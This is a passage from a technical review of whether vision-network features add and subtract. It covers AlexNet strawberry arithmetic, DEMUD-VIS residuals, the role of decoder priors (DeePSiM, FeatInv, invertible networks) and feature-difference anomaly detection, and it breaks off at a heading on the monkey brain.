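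### How much weight the examples can bear

The arithmetic experiments are on a far smaller scale than the rest of the study. Lee and colleagues generated 6.5 million images for their similarity and classifier tests, but for the arithmetic they chose two examples to discuss and summarised the others in a short paragraph. They did not report how many combinations they tried, how many failed at each layer or what counted as a match, so it is unclear how many experiments "consistently" refers to. The project page by Lee, Yang and Wang shows only cosine similarities, and the interactive page adds the networks' confidence in the correct class, but no arithmetic.

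The arithmetic also has no numerical score. One could test whether the sum lies closer to the features of the correct arrangement of three strawberries than to those of many other arrangements. This test would need no decoder and would give a success rate for each layer.

A control with random vectors would matter most for subtraction. Two strawberries vanish when the vector representing them is subtracted, but they might also vanish when a random vector of the same length is subtracted, because the decoder is working on a vector unlike any in its training data. Nobody can rule this out from the published pictures. The objection is weaker for addition, since at fc6 and fc7 a new strawberry appeared where the second operand had one, and a random vector would be very unlikely to put it there.

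Both examples also combine strawberries with more strawberries, so the operands differ only in the number and positions of the objects. These examples suit a study of position, but they do not show what happens when the objects are of different kinds. The features of a strawberry plus those of a dog might decode to a strawberry beside a dog, or to a single blurred object with properties of both. The further experiments did use various objects, but the paper shows none of them and does not report whether any sum mixed two kinds.

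The white page is the easiest setting. Every image being added or subtracted has the same background, so a single vector b describes it, and an object changes only the pixels it covers. In photographs, objects cast shadows and hide different things behind them. Two photographs also rarely have the same background, so the sum of their features would include both backgrounds as well as the objects. Lee and colleagues recommend larger experiments with more sizes of cut-out and with backgrounds of different colours and textures.

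### Other networks

There appears to be no published repeat of the experiment on AlexNet or another network. One practical obstacle is that DeePSiM's decoders fit only AlexNet's layers, so each new network would need its own. VGG16, a deeper classifier, would be a natural next choice because it also has layers called fc6 and fc7, and Lee and colleagues' interactive page already includes its features from before and after the ReLU.

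The closest related work is *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs images from a classifier's logits, the class scores that correspond to AlexNet's fc8. Its decoder is based on BigGAN, an image generator that normally starts from a class label. The paper examines how changing the logits affects the reconstructions, but its abstract does not mention adding or removing objects. With a similar decoder, one could try the strawberry sums on the class scores of newer networks, the layer where the arithmetic did worst in AlexNet.

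## Subtracting familiar content to show what is new in an image

Lee and Wagstaff retrained their decoder for DEMUD-VIS, a method that searches a large collection of photographs for images unlike those it has already selected. For each new selection, the method displays two decoded pictures, one of the familiar content and one of the new content. It therefore subtracts the features of ordinary photographs with different backgrounds, whereas the published strawberry examples removed strawberries from a white page.

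### The reconstruction and the residual

The search algorithm, DEMUD, is older than its use on photographs. Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD*, designed it to help scientists find unusual items in large data sets. At each step, DEMUD selects the item that its model of the earlier selections reproduces worst, and then adds that item to the model. For an item with feature vector x, the model's reconstruction is

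x̂ = UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ,

where μ is the mean of the earlier selections and the columns of U are the main directions in which those selections vary. The algorithm finds these directions by singular value decomposition (SVD). Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps the part of x − μ that lies along them and drops the rest. The residual is r = x − x̂, and its length is the item's novelty score.

The features in Wagstaff's original data had physical meanings, so a scientist could interpret the residual directly. One data set described 214 glass fragments by their refractive index and chemical composition. The first fragment selected, from a container, had 5.4 percentage points more potassium and 2.8 points less silicon than its reconstruction. DEMUD-VIS replaces such measurements with activations from CaffeNet's fc6, fc7 or fc8. A scientist can't interpret 4,096 activations directly, so the method decodes both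 the reconstruction x̂ and the residual r into images.

Lee and Wagstaff let U keep as many directions as possible, so the model is low-dimensional only while it contains few images. With one earlier image, the reconstruction is that image's own feature vector, and the residual is the plain difference between two images, as in the strawberry experiment. With more, the reconstruction is the mixture of earlier vectors that comes closest to x, with weights that add up to 1. (This and the algebra below follow from the formula if the SVD uses vectors measured from their mean. They are not published results.)

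For example, suppose a network with four units has seen a lemon and a leaf, and the new image is a daisy.

| Vector | Yellow | Green | Dark centre | Common to all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaf | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Daisy | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Reconstruction of the daisy | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The closest mixture is seven eighths lemon and one eighth leaf. Subtracting it removes most of the yellow and leaves the dark centre unchanged. It also removes everything in the last column, because weights that add up to 1 reproduce a shared value exactly. The residual therefore lacks a baseline, as the uncorrected strawberry difference did.

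### A daisy, a bus and a tree

The real daisy came from a collection of yellow objects. With fc7 features, DEMUD-VIS selected it third. Its decoded reconstruction showed mostly lemons, which have a similar colour but the wrong structure. The decoded residual showed the flower's dark centre and the radial texture of its petals, with little yellow. With fc6 features, the third selection was a school bus. Its reconstruction, made from a lemon and a daisy, was yellow but lacked the windows, wheels and stop sign, which appeared in a washed-out residual.

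Both examples come early in the search, when the model has seen only two images. Lee and Wagstaff acknowledge that nearly everything in an image is new then, so the residual picture often looks almost like the original. The daisy residual's resemblance to a daisy is therefore weak evidence that the subtraction worked. The loss of yellow is better evidence, since the original flower had plenty of it.

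The missing yellow also shows how this method differs from subtracting a second image. Suppose features add perfectly, and the new photograph has the features s + a, where s is a familiar scene that the model can reproduce exactly and a is the change made by a new object. The residual is then

r = a − UUᵀa.

Even in a perfectly additive network, the residual equals the new object's features only if those features have no component along the directions in which the earlier images vary. If the earlier images show lemons and the new object is a yellow flower, the subtraction also removes some of the flower's yellow. Unlike the strawberry subtraction, this one has no target image to compare the residual with, because no photograph shows a daisy without the properties it shares with lemons.

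After 14 images, U spans at most 13 of the 4,096 dimensions in fc6, so removing U would take away only about 0.3% of a random vector's squared length. A new object with little in common with the earlier images could overlap little with U and keep nearly all of its features.

The clearest published example of this comes from Lee and Wagstaff, who reversed the search so that it selected the image with the lowest reconstruction error. After 14 images, half of them of yellow rapeseed flowers, it selected a rapeseed scene with a single tree at the top left. The reconstruction contained everything except the tree, and only the tree remained in the residual. This is close to removing the background from a photograph. However, it is only one example, and the paper reports no success rate. One could test the result by erasing the tree with an image editor, computing the features of the edited photograph,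 and checking whether x minus those features points in the same direction as r.

The stonefly photographs all have a plain blue background, which was also absent from the residual of a newly selected insect, while the insect's light markings remained. From the Curiosity rover's images of Mars, the method selected two of an ultraviolet sensor, taken 772 Martian days apart. The reconstruction of the second image showed the sensor clean, and the residual emphasised its darker, dusty appearance.

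### Two repairs to the subtraction

The decoder could not handle unmodified residuals, first because of their sign. An entry in r is positive when a unit's value is higher than its reconstruction and negative when it is lower. Setting the negative entries to zero, as a ReLU does, would make "less than expected" look the same as "as expected". In the glass data, for instance, the second selection had 6.1 percentage points less potassium than its reconstruction, one of its largest residuals, and clipping would have erased it. Lee and Wagstaff therefore retrained the decoder on values from before the ReLU.

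Retraining lets the decoder accept negative values, but a picture still has no obvious way to show that something is missing. *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets* (Wagstaff and Lee, 2018), an earlier version of the work with a blurrier decoder, describes a rover photograph whose ground was less red than the ground in a previous selection. The decoded residual showed this lack of red as yellow and green, which a viewer could easily mistake for new green content.

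The second problem was the unnatural range of a residual's values, which a constant shift repaired for fc6. The shifted value of each entry j is

r_shifted,j = r_j + (mean of x − mean of r).

If the entries of x average −3 and those of r average 0, the shift lowers every entry of r by 3 and preserves the differences between entries. Since units differ in their usual values, many could still be outside their normal range. Photographs have no common blank page whose features one could add instead, and adding the nearest substitute, μ, would add back the average of the familiar images. No obvious correction restores natural values and also keeps the familiar content out.

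The reconstructions needed no shift, which makes sense if they are mixtures of real feature vectors with weights that add up to 1. The residuals at fc7 also needed no shift. Lee and Wagstaff note that fc7 has fully connected layers on both sides, whereas fc6 follows the convolutional layers and fc8 comes just before the final class probabilities, but this does not explain why the residuals at fc6 and fc8 needed a shift.

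At fc8, the shift was not enough. For a photograph of rapeseed, the reconstruction contained a badly deformed school bus, and the residual was blurred and inaccurate. The value range of residuals cannot fully explain these results, because the reconstruction failed too.

### The layer with the worst pictures found the most

Lee and Wagstaff also measured how quickly the search found new classes of object. They counted the classes found after each selection, added up these counts, and expressed the total as a percentage of the total for a perfect search. The table gives these scores for DEMUD with each type of feature and for random selection.

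| Collection | Images | Classes | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 | Pixels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, balanced | 1,000 | 20 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 94.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes with one image each | 510 | 20 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, yellow objects | 445 | 10 | 89.8 | 84.1 | 93.3 | 61.3 | 79.2 |
| Mars rover | 6,712 | 25 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
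| Stoneflies | 1,362 | 9 | 67.6 | 84.0 | 95.4 | 45.4 | 80.1 |

fc8 was best on every collection, although its pictures were the hardest to interpret. fc6 gave the clearest pictures but did worse than random selection on the stoneflies. The search uses only the length of a residual and never decodes it, so the fc8 residuals contained useful information that the decoder could not turn into a picture. A bad picture is therefore poor evidence that a subtraction has failed.

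However, the high scores do not show that features add, because a photograph of a new class can lie far from all mixtures of earlier photographs even if its features are not the sum of its parts' features.

Lee and Wagstaff also compared DEMUD with an ordinary SVD of the whole collection, which did far worse. The comparison is flawed because, with the maximum number of directions, this SVD reproduces every image perfectly, so all the residuals should be zero and the ranking depends on rounding errors. In the 2018 version, Wagstaff and Lee kept only 50 directions, and the ordinary SVD scored 76.0 on the Mars images with fc6 features, compared with 39.5 in the later paper. DEMUD still did better in 2018, with 89.6.

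### What the user study measured

To find out whether the pictures helped people, Lee and Wagstaff ran an online survey using the first 20 images that DEMUD-VIS selected from the yellow objects. For each image, participants judged whether it contained something new compared with the earlier ones. The answers ranged from "Yes: new type of object" to "No: duplicate of previous object", with a "Not sure" option. Lee and Wagstaff randomly assigned participants to see either the images alone or the images with both decoded pictures, labelled "known content" and "new content".

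The researchers received 399 responses, of which 280 were complete, 159 without the decoded pictures and 121 with them. Of the people who saw the pictures, 61% finished, compared with 80% of the others, and those who did finish tended to have more education. The two groups were therefore no longer fully comparable, despite the random assignment.

The researchers had expected the pictures to make people more confident. Instead, people who saw them answered "Not sure" about four times as often as people who didn't (30 of 2,420 answers, against 9 of 3,180), though it was rare in both groups. Those who saw the pictures also answered "Yes" slightly more often overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

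The effect of the pictures varied by image. People who saw the pictures were more likely to answer "Yes" for three images: corn with a green can, a daisy with a yellow centre, and a bunch of bananas with a prominent stem and very green fruit. All three classes had appeared before, so the paper suggests that the pictures drew attention to new details. But people who saw the pictures were less likely to answer "Yes" for the first daisy, the first corn and the first spaghetti squash. The paper suggests that they may not have learned to interpret the pictures so early in the survey.

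If class labels decide what counts as a new type of object, the pictures made answers less accurate on all six images. That standard is too strict for the green can, which was a new object. Still, the study shows at most that the pictures changed some judgements. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the paper reports no correction for this. A third group shown pictures decoded from unrelated images would have shown whether the pictures' content mattered or whether any extra picture makes people look more closely.

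These answers cannot show whether a residual equals the features of the new content. A residual could help people even if it exaggerated a green can and omitted everything else, and an exact residual could confuse them if the decoder rendered it badly.

The earlier study by Wagstaff and colleagues, which didn't use a decoder, had a more encouraging result. A planetary scientist classified 20 mineral spectra, first without and then with the residuals marked on them, and accuracy rose from 25% to 50%. The scientist was the only participant and saw every spectrum twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

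### Feature differences in recent work

Recent defect-detection methods keep the subtraction but do not need the decoder. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) applies the same reconstruction formula to DINOv2, a vision transformer that produces a feature vector for each 14-by-14-pixel patch. It fits the formula to one to four flawless images of a product, plus 30 rotated copies of most of them. It then computes residuals for every patch of a test image and displays their squared lengths as a heat map.

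With one flawless image per category, the method scored 97.1% on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of industrial photographs. The score is the probability that a random defective image ranks above a random flawless one. The patch's position in the grid shows where the defect is, so the feature vector need not encode its location. A heat map shows where an image is unusual, but not how. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) extends the method by fitting several local models instead of one.

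Random noise can produce a large residual even when an image contains no new object or defect. For each patch vector in an image, *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) finds the most similar patch vector in a set of flawless images and subtracts it. Muhamath set an alarm threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of flawless bottle photographs. When Muhamath added random noise to these photographs, the same threshold flagged all of them.

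Muhamath tried to separate the two causes by discarding the part of the residual that many patches share. This brought the false alarms on noisy bottles back to 5%. But the average detection score on four other products without added noise fell from 0.989 to 0.913, because real defects also produce residuals that many patches share. The same ambiguity affects DEMUD-VIS, whose residuals could reflect a change in lighting as easily as a new object.

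Researchers disagree about whether to subtract features when comparing two photographs of the same scene. *Show Me the Change You Want* (2026) lists feature differencing as one of the established ways to detect change. *Image Difference Grounding with Natural Language* (2025) instead trains a module to emphasise what differs between two images and suppress what they share. For satellite and aerial images, *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) abandons explicit difference features on the grounds that computing them damages the meaning of the original features.

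## How much of the decoded picture comes from the decoder

A decoded picture depends partly on the feature vector and partly on the decoder's general prior about images. When the vector comes from a real photograph, the prior mainly fills in detail that the features have lost. When the vector is a sum or difference of feature vectors, the prior can hide a failure, because the decoder can return a convincing picture even if no image has that vector.

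### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, decode features without training a second network. They start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the features of the picture come close to a given vector v. The search minimises

‖f(x) − v‖² / ‖v‖² + R(x),

where R(x) is a prior, a penalty on images that look unnatural. One part of it penalises extreme pixel values. The other penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches. Neither part contains any information about particular objects, so a recognisable flamingo in the result must come from the network's features.

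Mahendran and Vedaldi tried this on 100 photographs with a close copy of AlexNet. They measured the distance between v and the features of the picture they found, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two photographs. The error was 18.6% at fc6, 17.1% at fc7 and 8.5% at fc8. Yet the pictures from the deepest layers were far from the originals. Those decoded from a photograph of a flamingo showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and scales.

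So extra objects can appear even when the vector comes from one unaltered photograph. The extra strawberry in AlexNet's fc7 and fc8 may therefore not come from the feature arithmetic, although it was produced with a different decoder. The duplicated flamingos do not show that the features had lost all information about position, since Dosovitskiy and Brox later recovered rough positions from the same layers. Perhaps position affects these features so little that a picture with several flamingos matches them almost as well as a picture with one.

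With a much weaker prior, the error in matching the features fell to 12.4% at fc6 and 5.3% at fc8, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. Evidently, many unnatural images have almost the same features as a given photograph, and only the prior keeps the search from producing them.

### Learning the prior from photographs

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the hand-made prior with one that a network learns from ImageNet. Their decoder produces the average of the images that fit a feature vector, so the result is blurry where those images differ. They also tested it on vectors between the feature vectors of two photographs.

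If AlexNet's features were an affine function of the pixels, the vector halfway between f(A) and f(B) would be the feature vector of a double exposure, with both photographs visible at half strength. Decoding from the last convolutional layer produced a simple overlay like this, but decoding from fc6 produced a morph, in which one image smoothly turned into the other. The morph could mean that fc6 is far from affine for such images, or it could come from the decoder, which was not trained on double exposures. The decoder for the convolutional layer was not trained on them either, but it had less missing information to fill in, since its error on real photographs was about half as large.

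Pictures decoded from fc8 depended little on the five highest class scores and much more on the small values of the other classes. If those small values hold most of a scene's layout, modest additivity errors spread over many classes could spoil a picture even when the top scores are right. This may be partly why the strawberry addition failed at fc8.

Given random vectors, this decoder produced somewhat natural images, while a decoder trained together with AlexNet produced much less natural ones. From this comparison, Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that decoding the ordinary AlexNet's features requires a strong prior, because those features leave so much of the image undetermined.

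### DeePSiM and the reward for sharpness

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, tried to remove the blur. They illustrate its cause with a pattern of black and white stripes. If a decoder draws the stripes one stripe-width out of place, every pixel is wrong, whereas a plain grey image has half the error. A decoder that minimises pixel error therefore does better to draw grey when it cannot determine where the stripes go.

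DeePSiM, the decoder that Lee and colleagues used in a retrained version, minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img.

The image loss L_img is the squared pixel error. The feature loss L_feat is the squared distance between the features another network computes for the decoded picture and for the original. Features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer worked best. The adversarial loss L_adv comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish decoded pictures from real photographs. L_adv is low when the discriminator classifies the decoded picture as real.

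When the decoder for fc6 was trained with the image loss alone, its pictures were blurred. Adding the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they no longer corresponded to the objects in the original, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurred prediction satisfies both losses. With the feature loss but no adversarial loss, the pictures were very noisy. Leaving out only the image loss caused artefacts at the borders and made training less stable.

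The second of these results is a reason for caution about sharp pictures in general. DeePSiM's feature loss penalizes differences between the decoded picture and the original, but only during training, when there is an original to compare with. None of the losses is active when DeePSiM decodes a sum of two vectors.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also compared decoders on real photographs. In the table, 100% is the average distance between two different photographs, measured in pixels or in features.

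| Decoder | fc6, pixel error | fc6, feature error | fc8, pixel error | fc8, feature error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Mahendran and Vedaldi | 80% | 19% | 84% | 9% |
| 2015 decoder | 51% | – | 58% | – |
| 2016 decoder, image loss only | 46% | 79% | – | – |
| DeePSiM | 55% | 48% | 63% | 29% |

At fc6, the decoder with the lowest pixel error has the highest feature error. Its pictures are blurred, and their features are nearly as far from the original's as those of a randomly chosen photograph. The search has the highest pixel error and the lowest feature error, and DeePSiM is between the two on both measures.

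In another test, the researchers decoded a vector, computed the features of the resulting picture, decoded those, and repeated the cycle up to 20 times. DeePSiM's pictures changed little over several rounds, while those from a decoder trained with only the image loss quickly drifted from the original. This stability is reassuring for real photographs, but it would be weaker evidence for a sum of features, because a decoder that turned every unusual vector into the same ordinary picture would also be stable.

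### What a convincing picture leaves open

Training constrains a decoder's output only for the feature vectors of its training images and perhaps of similar images. Given other feature vectors, a decoder trained to produce natural-looking pictures will often still produce one. So if f(A) + f(B) decodes to a clean image of three strawberries, an extra strawberry may come from the decoder alone, and the image does not show that f(A) + f(B) is the feature vector of the target.

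The re-encoding check compares f(D(v)) with v, and the resulting error should be judged against the error for real photographs, which averages 48% with DeePSiM at fc6. An error of 50% for a sum is therefore about as good as one could hope for, whereas 90% would suggest that the picture does not represent the vector. A small error does not guarantee a recognizable picture, since the search with a weak prior gave an error of 12% at fc6 with pictures that showed almost nothing recognizable.

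Decoding f(target) with the same decoder can show whether an error comes from the arithmetic or from the layer or decoder. Even if f(target) and the vector produced by the arithmetic both decode to the correct picture, the two vectors may still differ, because different vectors can decode to the same image.

A control with random vectors is useful for sums as well as differences. If A's strawberries still appear in the decoded picture when we add a random vector of the same length as f(B) − f(blank) to f(A), then seeing them in the picture decoded from the real sum is poor evidence of additivity.

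If an object appears with one decoder's prior and vanishes with another's, it probably came from the prior. Agreement between decoders is weaker evidence of where an object came from, because decoders trained on the same photographs can share the same bias.

### Networks with an exact inverse

Some networks need no separate decoder. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built *i-RevNet*, an ImageNet classifier that can be run backwards from any point before its final projection onto the classes. It keeps all the information about the image until that projection, so good classification does not require discarding any earlier.

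A step can be reversible without being affine. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, and the step turns (p, q) into (p, q + max(0, p)). Subtracting max(0, p) from the second value recovers the image exactly. Let the blank page be (0, 0), the picture with only object A be (2, 0), and the picture with only object B be (−3, 0), so that the picture with both is (−1, 0).

| Image | Pixels | Features |
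|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| B | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| A and B together | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Corrected sum | – | (−1, 2) |

Applying the exact inverse to the corrected sum gives the image (−1, 2), whose second pixel is wrong by 2. A trained decoder that had only seen images with q = 0 might have produced (−1, 0) instead, which would have hidden the error.

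Jacobsen and colleagues used their inverse to reconstruct images from linear interpolations between the features of natural images. *MintNet* (2019) similarly blends the features of four images in another invertible network and maps the blend back to pixels. In such networks the re-encoding check succeeds automatically, apart from numerical error, and no learned prior corrects the picture. The strawberry sums would therefore test additivity directly, with the picture compared against the target pixel by pixel. The result would not apply to AlexNet, because an invertible network keeps image information that AlexNet loses.

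### A diffusion model as decoder

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses one to decode the last feature map before pooling in three newer classifiers: ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and SwinV2 (a vision transformer). In ResNet50, this map has 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 values each.

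They enlarge this map to 32 by 32 cells, pass it through a small convolutional network and feed the result to a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model. The ControlNet adds its outputs to those of the original model, whose weights stay fixed. Its connecting layers start with zero weights, so it doesn't change the diffusion model's output at first. They then train the ControlNet on ImageNet to help predict the noise in a noisy photograph, given that photograph's feature map. The training never compares re-encoded features with the original map, so the re-encoding check is a fair test.

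The researchers decoded 10,000 validation photographs, ten from each class. They also trained versions that received only the map's average over all cells, copied to every position. In the table, "cosine" is the median similarity between corresponding cells of the original and re-encoded maps. "Class match" is how often the classifier's first guess for the original was among its first five for the decoded picture. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, and lower is better.

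| Network | Features given to the decoder | Cosine | Class match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Full map | 0.40 | 87% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Full map | 0.61 | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Full map | 0.57 | 95% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | Average only | 0.09 | 47% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Average only | 0.18 | 42% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Average only | 0.14 | 47% | 36.2 |

Pictures decoded from the full feature maps of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the originals, including in colour and fine detail. Those decoded from ResNet50 had the right composition but often different colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the features, because ConvNeXt and SwinV2 had similar scores despite their different designs.

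The lower half of the table is direct evidence that a decoder can produce plausible pictures that barely match the features. The researchers consider the FID scores there acceptable, and they put the diffusion model's score at about 29 when it is given only class names. Yet the re-encoded features have almost nothing in common with the originals. The averaged features also needed much stronger guidance from the text prompt, a fixed request for a high-quality, detailed and professional image, to produce natural-looking results.

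However, the cosines for averaged features exaggerate the failure if the researchers scored them cell by cell, as their description implies. A picture with the right objects in the wrong places would then get a low score even if it matched the average perfectly. The class match is less affected by misplaced objects, but it also fell by about half.

Neukirch and colleagues also fed pictures decoded from one network's full maps into the other two networks, and the class match stayed between 85% and 95%. Pictures that only fit the quirks of one classifier, like the unnatural ones from the search with a weak prior, would probably transfer less well.

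### Mixtures of two feature maps

Neukirch and colleagues also decoded weighted averages of two ConvNeXt maps, wf(A) + (1 − w)f(B), for different w. The cosine between the average and the re-encoded picture was highest at w = 0 and w = 1, where the maps are unmixed, and usually lowest at equal weights. They took this to indicate that averaging two feature maps is "in general not a well-defined operation". Still, some of the decoded pictures looked sensible, showing the foreground object of one photograph, such as a bird, in the landscape of the other.

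Alternatively, the decoder may have failed. It was trained only on maps of single photographs, and an equal mixture of two maps is the mixture furthest from both. An image with the mixed features might exist even if the decoder didn't produce it. The paper offers no way to detect maps outside the decoder's scope, and lists this as a limitation for both of its applications. Searching directly for pixels that match the mixed features, starting from the decoded picture, could help show whether the decoder failed. If the search found a natural image with a much better match, the decoder was at fault.

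The dip at equal weights would also occur if the decoder drew only one of the photographs. Suppose f(A) and f(B) are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine between their equal mixture and f(A) is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the decoder drew only photograph A, with its usual cosine of 0.61 and an error unrelated to B, the match with the mixture would be about 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.43. This calculation uses only the definition of the cosine and is not a published result. We therefore cannot tell from a lower score at equal weights whether the decoder combined the photographs badly or drew only one. The bird in its new landscape is better evidence of a combination, but it is one example that people judged by eye.

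Whichever reading is right, a mixture is not a sum. Write m for the equal mixture of f(A) and f(B). The corrected sum is

f(A) + f(B) − f(blank) = f(blank) + 2(m − f(blank)),

so it lies in the same direction from the blank page as m but twice as far away. In an additive network, m contains the baseline once and each object at half strength, like a double exposure. The corrected sum contains both objects at full strength. A mixture stays between two vectors that the decoder can handle, while a sum goes beyond them. Success with mixtures is therefore no guarantee for sums, and failure with mixtures does not settle whether features add, because ordinary photographs are not double exposures and have no common blank page.

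The researchers also replaced the cells in one region of a feature map with cells from another photograph's map. The decoded picture changed mainly in that region. The replacement involves no addition, but it would give the same map as the corrected sum if every cell responded to at most one object.

### Reducing one concept

Another experiment with FeatInv comes closer to subtraction. Neukirch and colleagues split each feature vector φ into parts that belong to different concepts, using a method that represents each concept by a set of directions in feature space. They then reduced one concept to a quarter of its strength:

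φ′ = φ − 0.75 φ_c,

where φ_c is the part that belongs to concept c. A diffusion model gives a different picture for each random starting noise, so they decoded φ and φ′ from the same noise and compared the two pictures. They repeated this five times and took the median difference at each pixel.

For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the method found three concepts in ConvNeXt's features. Reducing one changed the sky or background in the picture, another changed the bird's head and breast, and the third changed the branches and leaves. The maps of these changes are much finer than the feature map's coarse grid.

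Reducing a concept worked better than strengthening it. Neukirch and colleagues suspect that strengthening produces vectors larger than any in the decoder's training data. If so, sums of features may decode poorly for the same reason, since adding features also increases a vector's size.

The experiment is easier than the strawberry subtraction for two reasons. The part being reduced comes from the photograph's own vector, so the experiment needs no second image with a matching background, and a quarter of that part remains, which keeps the result near the original. However, no target image shows what the bunting photograph should look like with 75% less head and breast. The changes show that the decoder responds to the concept in roughly the right place, which is a weaker claim than additivity.

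### Edits with a known target

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) make the comparison that the strawberry experiment lacked. They decode features from the vision transformer SigLIP2 with a network trained on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error. They then ask whether a simple change to the features has the same effect as a change to the pixels.

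In their main example, the researchers swapped red and blue in 1,024 photographs and computed the features before and after. From these pairs they estimated a single matrix Q that turns the original feature vector of each patch into the new one. They required Q to preserve the lengths of vectors and, like a colour swap, to restore the original when applied twice. They then applied Q to the features of new photographs and decoded the result. For comparison, they swapped the colours in the pixels of the same photographs, computed the features and decoded those. The two decoded pictures were nearly identical.

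This comparison cancels many of the decoder's faults, because any blur or distortion it adds to one picture should also appear in the other. The researchers also fitted Q without using the decoder, and trained the decoder on separate photographs, without the swapped images or Q, so neither could have adapted to the other. They acknowledge that edited features might still lie in regions the decoder's training did not cover, and they leave open how well the decoder works there.

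A matrix that reduced blue by 10% also behaved as expected. Repeated use removed more and more blue, as the same operation does on pixels. Another matrix, fitted to turn the features of greyscale photographs into those of coloured ones, worked well for grass, sky, trees and skin, whose colours vary little. That result is harder to interpret, because decoders can add such colours on their own, as the 2015 decoder did with features that contained no colour. The right comparison would be the image decoded from the greyscale photograph's unedited features.

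These experiments concern colour, and each applies one matrix to the features of one image. They show that some changes to an image correspond to linear changes in its features. They do not show that the features of two objects add up to the features of an image containing both.

The same decoder could not test sums without modification. It rescales every patch vector to length 1 before decoding, so it would produce the same picture for the sum f(A) + f(B) as for the average, which is half that sum. Subtracting f(blank) from the sum would change the direction of the vectors and so distinguish the result from the average, but the decoder would still have no information about the result's length.

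### Using the source image to decode

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects to searching for images with matching features because too many images match. Three searches from different random starts matched the target features about equally well, but the resulting images looked little like the original. Shu argues that a trained decoder does not solve this problem, because its own prior helps determine the result.

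Shu's method instead sends the features back through the network layer by layer, using the network's derivatives at the source image and correcting each step with matrices fitted to other images. These matrices add no constant term, so a vector of zeros gives a blank result, and the method cannot insert a fixed template. Replacing the source image changes the result, which confirms that the result depends on the source as well as the features.

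A sum of feature vectors has no source image at which to take derivatives. One could take them at A, B, the blank page or the target, but each would give a different answer. The target is the most tempting choice, but also the most likely to mislead, because its derivatives already contain information about where all three strawberries are.

Shu's equations imply a further problem that the paper does not discuss. Once the source image is fixed, every step of the method is linear in the features, so the picture for f(A) + f(B) is exactly the picture for f(A) plus the picture for f(B), even in a network whose features do not add at all. The same is true of any linear decoder. Decoding a sum to the expected combination therefore would not show that the features add, and only a comparison with the decoded features of the target could reveal an error.

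### Many vectors for the same picture

Even a decoder without a learned prior can recover an image from features that have been heavily altered. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the features of 64 photographs and searched for images whose features matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of VGG19, the recovered images had a correlation above 0.9 with the originals even when the correlation between the noisy and original features was only 0.3. They found similar behaviour in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP, two vision transformers.

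Their searches usually included a prior that suppresses fine-grained artefacts. The prior came from the structure of an untrained network, not from other photographs, and they report that the findings also hold without it.

Redundancy in the features is a likely reason that errors in them often have little effect on the decoded picture. VGG19's layer conv3_1 represents an image of about 151,000 pixel values with about 803,000 numbers. Small changes to the image can therefore move the features in at most 151,000 independent directions, and on average no more than 19% of a random error's squared length lies along them. No small change to the picture can reproduce the rest of the error, so it has little effect on the search for a matching picture. Onoo and colleagues illustrate the same effect with 100 simulated neurons that respond to a single number. Even when noise moves the neurons' responses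 far from any normal pattern, the nearest normal pattern often still gives the right number.

The same tolerance could let a sum decode well despite large additivity errors, but it is unclear how often. Additivity errors are systematic rather than random, because they come from units that respond to the objects, and they may point in exactly the directions that change the picture. A doubled baseline is also a systematic error. The argument from redundancy does not apply in the same form to fc6, which has only 4,096 values, far fewer than the image has pixels. Deeper layers also tolerated less noise in the experiments.

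Onoo and colleagues propose, more radically, that a feature vector represents whatever can be recovered from it, regardless of which image produced it. On this definition, the fc6 sum represents three strawberries if a decoder recovers them, even if its entries differ greatly from the target's features. But what a vector represents then depends on the chosen decoder, and if the decoder's prior is strong enough, almost any vector would represent something. The definition also doesn't test additivity, which can fail even when every decoder produces the right picture.

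## Tests of additivity that use no decoder

A decoder can hide an additivity error or introduce one of its own. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing a network's responses directly, and they have done this in two ways. In one, they show the network two objects together and then each object alone. In the other, they mask several parts of a photograph, first all at once and then one at a time, and compare the changes in a class score.

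### Averaging in the monkey brain

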